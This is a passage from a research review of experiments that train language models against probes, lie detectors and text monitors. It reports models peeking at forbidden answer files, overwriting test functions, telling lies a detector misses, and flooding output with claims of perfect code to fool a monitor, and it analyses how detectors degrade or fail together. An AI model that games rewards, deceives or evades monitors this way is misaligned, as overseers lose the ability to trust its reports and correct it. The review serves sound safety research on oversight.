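Fel and colleagues compared all three designs on a task that rewarded cheating. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target and told the model not to open a separate file that contained the exact number. A correct answer on the n-th attempt earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, and a failure earned nothing. The model could earn the full reward by opening the file, which they call peeking, or honestly, by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

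They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each group had 32 attempts. The penalty was based on how an attempt's highest probe score at any token compared with those of the other attempts in its group.

With ordinary training, the peeking rate rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. A penalty on a random direction made no difference. All the penalties based on a cheating direction suppressed peeking within about ten updates, whether the score was attached or detached, and honest solving reached 0.96 to 0.98 by the end. These figures are averages over three random seeds. Discarding the attempts that peeked worked in only one of the three seeds, perhaps because discarding an attempt doesn't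 make peeking less likely.

The designs affected the original probe differently. Fel and colleagues ran each trained model on held-out attempts written by the original model and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on forbidden actions and its accuracy on permitted ones.

| Probe after 150 updates | Attached score | Other variants |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
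| Refitted | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.98 |

The original probe's balanced accuracy started at 0.98 and fell in every case, but it fell close to chance only with the attached score. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the attached score made the probe's scores for forbidden and permitted actions overlap or shifted all the scores together.

Opening a file leaves a record, so the researchers could confirm without a probe that the model had stopped peeking. The attached score improved the model's behaviour but made the probe that produced it unreliable. A developer relying only on that probe would have seen a low score and correctly concluded that the model was behaving well, but would have had little warning if the cheating returned.

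The improvement also carried over to chess puzzles, where another forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. After ordinary Countdown training, it opened the file 99% of the time. The models trained with a penalty opened it at most 0.4% of the time and solved between 48% and 71% of the puzzles honestly. The 71% came from scoring the text with a separate frozen model.

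Countdown comes closer than the earlier harmfulness experiments to the case that worries critics, because cheating earned the full reward. But honest play also earned it once the model had learned the pattern. Neel Nanda expected training on internals to work in this situation, since it only requires that fooling the detector be harder than learning good behaviour.

### Harmlessness with the gradient removed

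Fel and colleagues also removed the gradient from the harmfulness training that Libon and colleagues had designed. There was no task reward, so the harmfulness score was the only reward. Each token's penalty depended on its own harmfulness score and those of later tokens, with more distant tokens weighted less.

The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to about 0.6 within 50 updates when its score was attached, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 when the probe supplied only a reward.

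Another comparison further isolates the gradient's effect. Fel and colleagues took a training method that scored text with the frozen original model, then added a penalty whose gradient passed through a probe on the current model's activations. On Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.67 with the penalty and 0.82 without it. On Llama, it was 0.74 with the penalty and 0.84 without it. Both comparisons used one seed per setting, but AUROC was lower with the penalty on both models.

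The best results on harmful prompts came from a reward based on the difference between average activations for harmful and safe answers, computed on the frozen model. The table compares this reward with the attached probe. Harmfulness is the StrongREJECT score, and the safe prompts are harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
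|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, attached probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen-model reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, attached probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, frozen-model reward | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

The reward produced less harmful models, but they also refused more safe requests. Fel and colleagues chose saved versions of the models for low harmfulness, requiring each to answer at least 80% of a set of safe prompts and keep 95% of its general usefulness. Mistral barely met the 80% requirement. On safe prompts not used for selection, it answered 67%, compared with 91% after training on the attached probe. Stronger penalties from the attached probe could also bring Mistral's harmfulness below 0.05, but only by making it refuse too much or damaging its other answers.

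The reward changed the model's representation of harmfulness. On Mistral, the direction between safe and harmful answers turned by about 50 degrees under the frozen-model reward, almost as far as the 62 degrees under the attached probe. The original probe kept working in one case and failed in the other. A direction can turn because the difference between the two classes gains a component that the probe doesn't measure, which leaves the probe's signal intact. It can also turn because the component that the probe does measure has shrunk. A developer therefore can't tell from the angle alone whether a monitor has failed.

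When Fel and colleagues continued training with the frozen-model reward for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 and 0.86, and harmfulness stayed at 0.01. But the models answered harmful prompts with long moralizing speeches or strings of refusals that ran to the length limit, and they answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts. Since the models could not change how the frozen copy processed a text, training kept changing the text until it scored as well as possible.

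These models weren't hiding harmful help, and anyone reading a few answers would have noticed the fault. But it didn't show up in the probe's reliability, because the text wasn't harmful. The attached probe also ruined the text in long runs, and Mistral eventually produced mostly repeated letters.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy when they trained Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, to deal with false claims in its own long answers. The reward was a probe's score. One probe located factual claims and another estimated how likely each was to be false. When that estimate was high, the model chose to keep, retract or correct the claim and wrote a suitable response.

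Two more probes supplied the reward, one for retractions and one for corrections. Prasad and colleagues had trained them to imitate the judgments of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search. They ran the probes on the original Gemma's activations, then multiplied the score by ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic. A meaningless response that scored well on the probe would therefore receive little reward.

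After 360 training steps, the full system reduced false claims by 58%, mostly through corrections. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more accurate, which contributed 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves contributed another 13. With the same monitoring and correction system, the untrained model improved about as much as the trained model did with its corrections kept out of the answer, which was a 31% reduction. Much of the 58% reduction therefore didn't depend on training with the reward.

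The model showed little sign of having learned to avoid the probes. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't become vague. Prasad and colleagues also used the reward probes, run on the trained model's activations, to pick the best of 32 responses to each suspected error. The chosen responses succeeded about as often as when the probes ran on the original model's activations.

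That test used one seed and covered only how the probes rank possible corrections. The separate monitoring probes caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Prasad and colleagues didn't report these figures for the original model under the same conditions, so the missed claims could reflect limits the monitors had from the start. Gemini labelled the probes' training data and also judged the final results, so a consistent mistake could have affected both, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

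Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probe, though they say this might change with more optimization. Retracting a doubtful claim is fairly easy and earned a good reward, so training on this task put little pressure on the model to develop another solution.

### When an undetected lie earns more

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* examined the opposite case, in which a successful lie earns more reward than the truth. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one conversation, a company's finance chief asks the assistant in the company's app whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful reply reports this,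 and the deceptive reply denies it.

A linear lie detector fitted on 5% of the data helped label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, and these scores determined the preference labels. The detector influenced the model only through those preferences and, in some runs, through a reward model trained on them.

If a detector catches a share r of lies, an ordinary lie is worth on average

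2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

This is less than the reward for telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. With a detector that caught 57%, a model that lied without regard to the detector would have averaged a reward of only 0.29. Yet after GRPO training with such a detector, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 93% of its replies. Lying that often could earn more reward than telling the truth only if the model had learned to tell the kinds of lies the detector missed, and almost all its replies did score below the detection threshold.

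Three factors had a large effect on whether training produced honesty or evasion.

| Factor | What happened |
|---|---|
| Share of lies caught | Below about 70%, GRPO produced mostly deceptive models; with a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of replies were lies |
| Training method | With a detector that caught 82%, preference training by DPO produced 15% lies; DPO stayed below 25% for realistic detectors |
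| KL penalty | With a detector that caught about 70%, a weak penalty led to about 90% undetected lies, and a strong one brought lying close to zero |

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the training methods to exploration. GRPO has the model generate many replies and reinforces the ones that score highest, while DPO uses fixed pairs of existing replies. GRPO generally produced more deception when they gave it a reward model that predicted the true values more accurately. A strong KL penalty also limits exploration, because it penalizes replies that the honest starting model would rarely have written.

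The evasion must have come from the text, since Cundy and Gleave always computed the detector's scores from the original model's activations. It was also incomplete, because many lies below the threshold still scored well above honest replies. A lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. The researchers could measure lying independently of the detector because GPT-4o compared each reply with the facts in the conversation. Most lies outside such a dataset don't come with a record that contradicts them.

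These results show that removing the gradient doesn't make a detector safe to train on. They are consistent with the Countdown results because an honest Countdown player could earn as much reward as a cheat, while an honest model here earned half as much as a successful liar.

### Does a reward reach the same result more slowly?

In September 2026, commentators debated online whether a detached score avoids the problem or only delays it. Critics argued that reinforcement learning exists to optimize quantities that have no usable gradient, so it can also find a policy of lying without being detected if that is the best policy available. Slower learning might even make the problem worse, because the pressure against ordinary lying would also be weaker and the model would have more time to explore.

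One critic imagined a probe that missed a lie in only one of every 10,000 sampled responses. The Countdown training sampled 76,800 responses (150 updates of 512 attempts), so at that rate it would have produced about eight undetected lies, each of which training could reinforce. The largest training runs are much longer. Whether such lies would become more common depends on how much reward they receive compared with honest responses, as Cundy and Gleave's experiment illustrates.

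Defenders of detached scores replied that a reward changes which texts a model produces and affects the activations only indirectly, which they considered a more important difference than speed. One of them illustrated this by imagining a model in which the output of every matrix that writes to the running activation is rotated, and the reverse rotation is applied wherever a later matrix reads from that activation. Every layer still computes what it did before, so the model writes the same texts with the same probabilities, but a fixed probe now reads the wrong direction.

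An attached score can push a model towards a rotation that leaves all the text probabilities the same, because ∇sₜ is not zero along it. The detached gradient contains only ∇log π(τ|x), which is zero along any such change. Reinforcement learning therefore does not directly push the model towards this rotation, even if it would lower the score.

The critics answered that a model's activations produce its text, and the text already written affects later activations. So if the model happens to produce a lie whose activations escape the probe, the reward will make that lie more common. This argument is correct when the probe reads the activations of the model being trained. If the probe reads a frozen model instead, a change in the trained model's activations can't improve the reward unless it also changes the text.

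Both sides are therefore partly right. Cundy and Gleave's models learned to lie successfully, as the critics fear, without any gradient through the detector. Fel and colleagues found that detached scores did much less damage to the original probe, as the defenders would expect. The critics' complaint about short training still applies to detached scores computed on the current model. Fel and colleagues ran that design for only 150 updates on Countdown, where honest play earned as much reward as cheating. Their much longer harmlessness runs with the probe score as a reward used a frozen scoring model.

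A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* guessed that a reward would do more harm than a gradient because what the model learned would carry over to more probes. In the harmlessness runs, the attached score damaged original probes across many layers, whereas with the frozen-model reward, Llama's original probes stayed within 0.03 of the comparison model's at every layer, although Mistral's lost more in the final layers. But these models had mostly stopped giving harmful help, so the results don't show what would happen to other probes if a reward taught a model to hide its reasoning.

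### Keeping the reward away from beliefs

A more ambitious design would let a detector read the model's current beliefs while preventing the reward from changing those beliefs. Steven Byrnes (2026), an alignment researcher, proposes studying this in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He accepts Yudkowsky's and Mowshowitz's warnings about ordinary language models and thinks training them directly on interpretability tools is almost certainly a bad idea. But he argues that the human brain does something similar without failing in the same obvious way.

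Byrnes uses compassion as an example: people can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, without seeing or hearing it. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to what a person believes, and so takes input from a learned model of the world. But he thinks the brain stores beliefs and desires in different parts, updating beliefs to improve predictions and using rewards to change how desirable a thought or plan seems. In his simplified model, desires take a thought as input and return a score, much as a linear probe does with an activation.

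Suppose a system keeps its beliefs separate from its rewards, and a detector reads the beliefs and lowers the reward when it finds a plan to deceive someone. The lower reward makes the plan less attractive but doesn't directly change the beliefs the detector reads. A language model lacks this separation because training can adjust the same parameters to change either its beliefs or how attractive a plan is.

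Byrnes soon added a correction. A system might already have two deceptive plans available, one that triggers the detector and one that doesn't. If it happened to try the undetected plan, the reward would encourage it to do so again. It might also reach such a plan gradually, if intermediate plans earned slightly more reward. Byrnes still claims that the reward would not directly create an undetected plan that the system's beliefs did not already contain. That would limit the search for ways to evade the detector, but it would still allow the kind of selection that occurred in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

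He doesn't think the human version is robust either. A person can fully understand that someone is suffering while that knowledge comes to motivate them less. In that case, the detector could fail without any loss of knowledge.

Scoring text with a frozen model gives part of the protection Byrnes wants, because the reward can't alter the activations that the probe reads. But those activations don't come from the model being trained. If the trained model learns a new fact and then lies about it, the frozen copy's activations may represent the lie only as a plausible statement. Byrnes's design would read the beliefs of the model that is lying, including what it has learned since training began.

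Building such a system from a language model would require applying the reward only to the parameters responsible for desires. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested gradient routing, a method that restricts which parameters a given training signal can change. The commenter didn't know whether language models contain separate parameters for beliefs and desires, or whether developers could create that separation without making the models less capable. Even with that separation, training might weaken the detector indirectly.

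## Whether different kinds of detector fail independently

One reply to the case against held-out detectors is that detectors that use different evidence should not fail together. If training against detector A changes only the evidence that A uses, and detector B relies on other evidence, then B should separate good behaviour from bad as well as before. For example, if training against a probe defeats it, a text monitor may still work.

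A probe and a text monitor have very different designs, but the text a model writes affects both.

| Detector | What it reads | Changes that can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | The model's activations | Changes in the text, or in the activations behind it |
| Probe on a frozen copy of the original model | The copy's activations on the same text | Changes in the text |
| Text monitor | The answer, the written reasoning or both | Changes in the text |

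A model that changes its activations but writes the same text can fool only the first of these detectors. In the harmlessness experiments, for example, models that fooled a frozen probe did not fool a grader that read their answers. A change in the text can affect all three detectors. It might fool them all, or only the text monitor, as when a model stops writing down its plans but still represents them in its activations.

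### Two meanings of independence

Two detectors can be independent in the sense that they don't share blind spots. If each misses 10% of cheating answers and their misses are unrelated, only 1% escape both, but if they miss the same answers, 10% do. Language-model judges fall short of this kind of independence because their errors are correlated.

Two detectors can also be independent in that training against one doesn't make the other worse. Developers need a held-out detector to have this second kind of independence, which the first kind doesn't guarantee. If training against detector A leaves only the cheats that A already missed, detector B will still catch 90% of them if the two detectors' misses are unrelated, and none if B misses everything A misses. But training can also produce answers unlike any that the developers used to compare the detectors, and B's record on the old answers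 is then a poor predictor of how well it will do on the new ones.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that the pattern of a monitor's errors can matter more than their number. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems that it could appear to solve by overwriting the function that tested its code. They simulated some monitors by flipping 10% or 30% of the correct labels at random. These simulated monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real probes and text monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

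The model couldn't learn to exploit random errors, because nothing in an answer predicted them. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points and the penalty was 3, so cheating against the 90% accurate monitor earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Real monitors make errors that follow patterns, and a model that finds such a pattern can avoid most of the penalty.

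### Six detectors and an easy cheat

In July 2026 the research group Aether published experiments on the second kind of independence. The group trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python functions. The model could see a test, and its task score depended only on whether its code passed that test, so it could cheat by writing code that returned the expected result. Models that did not cheat passed at most about 60% of the time, so cheating could raise the score.

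The reward was 1 for passing the test, minus a coefficient λ times the training detector's suspicion score (between 0 and 1). With λ = 1, a cheat that the detector was certain about earned nothing. Aether also tried λ = 0.5 and a λ that rose from 0 to 1 during the run, to give cheating more chance to develop.

Aether used six detectors. Four were text monitors, two built from a weak model (Claude Haiku 3, with an AUROC of 0.90 on example cheats) and two from a strong one (DeepSeek's chat model, with 0.99). For each model, one monitor read only the answer and the other also read the written reasoning. The other two detectors were linear probes. One was a general deception probe, and Aether had fitted the other to human-written cheats and honest solutions for the same kind of problem. In each run, Aether used one detector for the penalty and held out the other five.

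Both probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so only changes in the text could affect them. The experiments therefore test whether text that evades one kind of detector also evades another. They don't test the mechanism behind premise 3, in which training damages representations that many detectors rely on.

### Measuring evasion and degradation

Aether tracked two quantities for each detector. The first was its mean suspicion of cheating answers, and a fall in this number is evasion. The second was d′ ("d prime"), a measure from signal detection theory:

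d′ = (mean suspicion of cheats − mean suspicion of honest answers) / standard deviation of the scores

A detector degrades when its d′ falls. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. A d′ of 0 therefore gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

The following invented detector flags any answer that scores above 0.5.

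| | Mean for cheats | Mean for honest answers | Standard deviation | d′ | Cheats flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 93% | 7% |
| Evasion only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 16% | almost none |
| Degradation only | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 93% | 69% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 16% | 7% |

A threshold of 0.25 restores the detector's original performance exactly after evasion alone. After degradation alone, the detector still catches nearly every cheat but also flags most honest work.

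### What carried over between text monitors and probes

The model rarely fooled the strong monitor when that monitor supplied the penalty, and it explored cheating mainly when the penalty was very low. It fooled the weak monitor more easily, and what it learned usually fooled the weak monitor's other version too. Training against text monitors also slightly lowered the probes' suspicion scores for cheats. Training against probes seemed to have a similar effect on the text monitors less often, and the estimates were very uncertain.

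Degradation followed a different pattern. Most detectors got slightly worse even in control runs without a penalty, probably because the model cheated more, which changed the mix of texts the detectors had to judge. After subtracting this decline, Aether found these average changes.

| Training detector | Change in held-out detectors |
|---|---|
| Strong text monitor | Most became better at separating cheats from honest answers |
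| Weak text monitor | The probes became worse |
| Probe | All the text monitors became clearly worse, perhaps more so than the other probe |

The last row counts most against the claim that different kinds of detector fail independently. The text monitor may have degraded more than a second probe did, even though a developer might choose it as a held-out check because it seems so unlike a probe. The error bars are wide enough that this ordering could be wrong.

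In the few cases where the strong monitor's suspicion scores for cheats fell, the other monitors' scores fell by about as much or more. Those drops were small, often from 1.0 to 0.9, so we would have to extrapolate far to predict what would happen if a model completely fooled the strong monitor. But the result gives no reason to expect weaker held-out detectors to catch what a stronger one misses.

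Mean suspicion tended to fall together across detectors more than d′ did, so evasion carried over more often than degradation. A held-out detector that has stopped flagging answers may therefore still give cheats higher suspicion scores than honest answers. Resetting its threshold could make it useful again, but this requires known cheats, as does refitting a probe.

### A run in which honest answers began to look suspicious

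In one run, Aether trained the model against the weak monitor that read both reasoning and answers. The model began writing, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect. This reduced the weak monitors' suspicion of cheats to zero.

The strong monitor failed differently. It still gave cheats high suspicion scores, but it gave honest answers higher scores than before, probably because the model praised its code in much the same way when the code was correct. For the version that also read the reasoning, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. If scores for cheats and honest answers are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold set to flag 5% of honest answers would have caught 98% of cheats before training and only 35% afterwards.

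The probes did worse still. Their d′ fell to about zero because cheats and honest answers both came to look suspicious.

Every detector got worse in this run, but in different ways. The weak monitor reported no problem, while the probes and the strong monitor flagged honest and dishonest answers alike. A developer who checked a few of the flagged answers would have seen the strange text. A held-out detector can therefore still alert developers to a problem after it has lost the ability to distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones.

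Aether trained one model in one environment a few dozen times, and advises against relying on any individual correlation. It also could not explain why some detectors degraded less when it trained against them than when it held them out. Before the experiments, its researchers could not have predicted whether training against a probe would make text monitors better or worse.

### Judges from other companies and probes at other layers

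Wong and colleagues found that text monitors from different companies also got worse together. In three runs, they penalised answers that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model judged to be cheating, and that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. They then gave the same answers to three held-out judges.

| Held-out judge | Drop in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19% to 50% |
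| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12% to 48% |

The held-out judges lost at least 70% as much accuracy as the training judge. All four received the same instructions, which may explain some of the shared weakness. Wong and colleagues say that stronger judges or better prompts might hold up better.

GLM 5.1 did much better when it supplied the penalty itself. Models trained against it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against the Qwen judge. Aether's strong monitor was also hard to fool when used in training, but it got worse in a run that trained against a weak monitor. A strong monitor used in training can penalise tricks that work on weaker monitors before they spread. When developers hold it out, nothing in training discourages answers that confuse it. A monitor's reliability when trained against is therefore weak evidence that it will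 be reliable when held out.

Wong and colleagues also applied a probe with a detached score to the trained model's own activations, which Aether's design ruled out. The model first learned to give cheating answers that the probe already misjudged. Later its activations shifted too, so that the same text received a lower score than it would have from the original model. Training against a detached score can therefore change a model's activations when the task is hard to do honestly and cheating earns a high reward.

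Those changes stayed mostly near the probe, which read layer 22. Probes fitted to the same data showed a smaller shift at layer 18, none at layer 9, and slightly higher suspicion scores at layers 27 and 35. A held-out probe several layers away would have avoided most of this part of the evasion, but not the part that came from the text. By contrast, when gradients ran through a harmfulness probe, the damage reached most of the network.

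### Training that helps several detectors at once

If detectors depend on the same text, making that text more informative should help them all. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to write reasoning that reveals more about the output that follows, without using any detector's score in the training.

For each prompt x, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. An output o that followed reasoning z earns that reasoning a reward of

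[log p(o|x, z) − log(average of p(o|x, zₖ) over all n)] / length of o

The reward is positive when the output is more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the model's other attempts. Suppose that, with two attempts, a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other attempt's reasoning. The average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the reasoning were so vague that both probabilities were equal, the reward would be zero. The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

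A model could also increase this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning.

They then tested whether detectors could predict, from part of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning, whether its answer would be unsafe. Two text monitors read the reasoning, and a linear probe read the model's activation at the last token of that reasoning. The table shows their balanced accuracy on three sets of harmful requests.

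| Test set | GPT-4.1-nano | Qwen3.5-35B | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

All nine figures rose. The share of unsafe answers fell on the first two test sets but stayed about the same on SORRY-Bench, so a change in behaviour doesn't explain all of the improvement.

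The method also partly repaired a model that had learned to conceal cheating from a text monitor. Afterward, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught 37.4% of the model's cheats, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Cheating fell from 86% of answers to 27%, mostly because the model wrote different reasoning that led to correct code. Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheats but also flagged 20.1% of the answers that weren't cheats.

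These results are the opposite of Aether's. Probes and text monitors improved together because both depend on what the model writes, which is also why they can get worse together. Anwar and colleagues did not train the improved models against a detector, so nobody knows whether the gains would survive such training. They studied models in controlled settings, and they or others had deliberately made several of those models hard to monitor.

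### Tools that explain activations

A tool that describes activations in words might be a better held-out check than a second probe, because it doesn't depend on one direction chosen in advance. Neel Nanda suggested activation oracles for this role. Natural language autoencoders, a related tool, use one language model to describe an activation and another to try to reconstruct the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reported that auditing agents given these autoencoders outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

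There is encouraging but indirect evidence that activation oracles keep working after a model changes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used an activation oracle to separate lies about a model's hidden goal from honest answers, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 1.00. The oracle had learned to read the model before further training gave the model its hidden goal, and the oracle needed no refitting. It also had access to every layer and every input token, while the study's probe read six layers and only the last exchange. But the model's further training aimed to create a hidden goal, whereas training against a detector could make activations harder to read.

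*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuned oracles could fail on particular concepts that linear probes could still identify from the same activations. In such cases the two tools complement each other, because the fault comes from the oracle's training and doesn't affect the probe.

An oracle is itself a language model, and Fel and colleagues note that when one model reports on another's internals, its answers may reflect its own knowledge instead of what the other model represents. A text monitor can detect that a résumé mentions gender, but it can't determine from the text whether a screening model's score depends on that. To answer such questions, developers need some access to the model's own computation, even if their tools for reading it are imperfect.

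*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these tools on 56 language models with known hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included deferring to users who are wrong and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Further training, either a milder form or a stronger one that penalised confessions directly, made the models less likely to confess. An investigating agent could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

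Chat and Petri, an automated testing tool, had partly different weaknesses, though chat did slightly better overall. With chat alone, the agent identified models that cared excessively about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but models that deferred to users in only 17. With summaries from Petri, the figures were 37 and 41.

But training the models not to confess also affected tools that didn't rely on confessions. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents, tools that read or altered activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% after the milder training. After the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 percentage points worse with these tools than without them. The training targeted only what the models wrote, so its effect may have carried over to their internals. Alternatively, the agent may have used the tools poorly, since Sheshadri and colleagues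 found that agents often overlooked useful evidence or followed false leads.

### A proposed experiment

A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposed using these models to measure carry-over directly. Researchers would collect several methods of detecting misalignment, train a model against one of them, and measure how much less often the model showed its hidden behaviour and how much worse the other methods became at detecting that behaviour when it still occurred. Repeating this with each method in turn would produce a table of which detectors fail together.

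Because the behaviours are known, researchers could tell whether a model has improved or has learned to hide them. Aether's experiments followed the same plan with six detectors and one kind of cheat. The larger version would cover 14 behaviours and could include activation oracles, which need no fitting to a particular concept.

It would also take a lot of compute. Training each of the 56 models once against each of the 12 additional tools from *AuditBench* would take 672 runs, plus control runs to separate the effect of the training pressure from ordinary drift. Many of the tools give an investigator evidence instead of a verdict, so they would first need a score that training could use. The agent's success rate is also noisy. At a true rate of 35.5%, the 16 investigations that Sheshadri and colleagues ran per model and tool give a standard error of 12 percentage points. Pooling all 56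 models would reduce it to about 1.6 points if the investigations were independent, which is enough to detect a general pattern but not to identify which behaviours caused it.

Successful training would also create a difficulty, because if training against one method removes the hidden behaviour, the other methods have nothing left to detect, and the remaining runs are the ones in which hiding was easiest. Because of this problem, Aether averaged only over runs in which the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point. The table would therefore show how often detectors fail together when training goes wrong, and researchers would have to report separately how often it does.

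The hidden behaviours in these models come from training on a single trait, which may make them easier to find than misbehaviour that emerges during ordinary training. A detector that keeps working in this experiment might still fail on a production model.

Nobody can test every pair of detectors on every new model, so developers would eventually need to predict which ones fail together. Duan began with ordinary model updates, training a predictor to rank probes by their risk of a large drop in performance. The predictor clearly beat a simple lookup table on kinds of update it had never seen, and measurements of the probes and activations helped it more than basic facts about the update. On an unfamiliar model, its advantage was too small to meet Duan's criterion, but the study included only two models, which gave the predictor little data for learning what models have in common. None of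 the updates trained a model against a detector, so a predictor for held-out checks would need examples from experiments like Aether's.

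## Whether a model can hide computation that its behaviour needs

The other reply to the case against held-out detectors is that training can't delete information while the model's behaviour still depends on it. If a model acts on a piece of information, that information has to pass through its activations to reach the output. Training can move the information or change its form, but a detector that reads the right activations in the right way should still find it.

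### Information on its way to the output

A complete cut is a set of activations that every path from the input to the output passes through. In a language model, the activations of all the tokens at one layer form a complete cut. Fel and colleagues point out that a single token's activation doesn't, because attention, which moves information between tokens, can bring in a concept from other positions. So a probe that reads only the last token can miss information that the model uses later.

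Let C be the concept, Z the activations at a complete cut and O the output. The output depends on the input only through Z, so the data-processing inequality applies:

I(C; O) ≤ I(C; Z)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing Z can't add information about C, so Z contains at least as much information about C as the output does.

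Suppose people check half of a model's tasks, and the model cheats on 90% of the unchecked tasks and 10% of the checked ones. Someone who sees only whether it cheated can guess with 90% accuracy whether people were going to check. The output therefore contains 0.53 bits of information about checking, out of a possible 1, and the activations at every layer must contain at least as much. A detector that reads the activations at any layer can also reach 90% accuracy by running the remaining layers and predicting a check only if the model doesn't cheat.

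An output can depend on a concept and still reveal nothing about it. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, "yes" is correct half the time, and the model lies on half of the questions regardless of the correct answer. Lying changes the answer every time, but a "yes" is as likely to be a lie as the truth, so I(C; O) is zero. If a late layer contained only the answer, no reader of that layer, however powerful, could detect lies better than chance. A reader that was also given the correct answer would always detect them. Lie detection may therefore require an earlier layer that still contains more than the answer.

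### Information that a detector can't use

Even when the information is present, the inequality guarantees only that some reader could recover it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with any topic as the original text. But a reader that can only process ordinary language would learn almost nothing from it.

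Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of permitted readers. Each reader f sees z and assigns a probability f[z](c) to each possible value c of the concept. The uncertainty that remains is

H_V(C|Z) = the lowest average of −log f[z](c) that any reader in V achieves

and the usable information is

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C|∅) − H_V(C|Z)

where ∅ means that the reader sees nothing. If V contains every possible reader, this is the ordinary mutual information.

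In the earlier example of land and water scenes with equal average activations, linear readers get 0 bits, while a reader that can multiply the activation's two numbers gets the full 1 bit.

Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, because decrypting a message increases it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a step creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. So although the information is guaranteed to be present at every layer, a particular kind of probe can fail at one layer and work at a later one, as happened with a linear probe after layer 9 of DINOv2.

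A detector is also limited by the number of labelled examples available. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from N labelled examples. The error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The bound is looser for a larger set of readers V, because a more flexible reader can fit chance patterns in the data. A developer who doesn't know how training has changed a concept's encoding needs a large V to allow for many possible encodings, and so needs more labelled examples of misbehaviour, which developers often lack.

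A held-out probe fitted before training has a further disadvantage, because it is a single reader chosen for the old activations, while the definition assumes the best reader in V for the current ones. The information-flow argument therefore supports refitting a detector much more than trusting an old one.

### A reader as strong as the later layers

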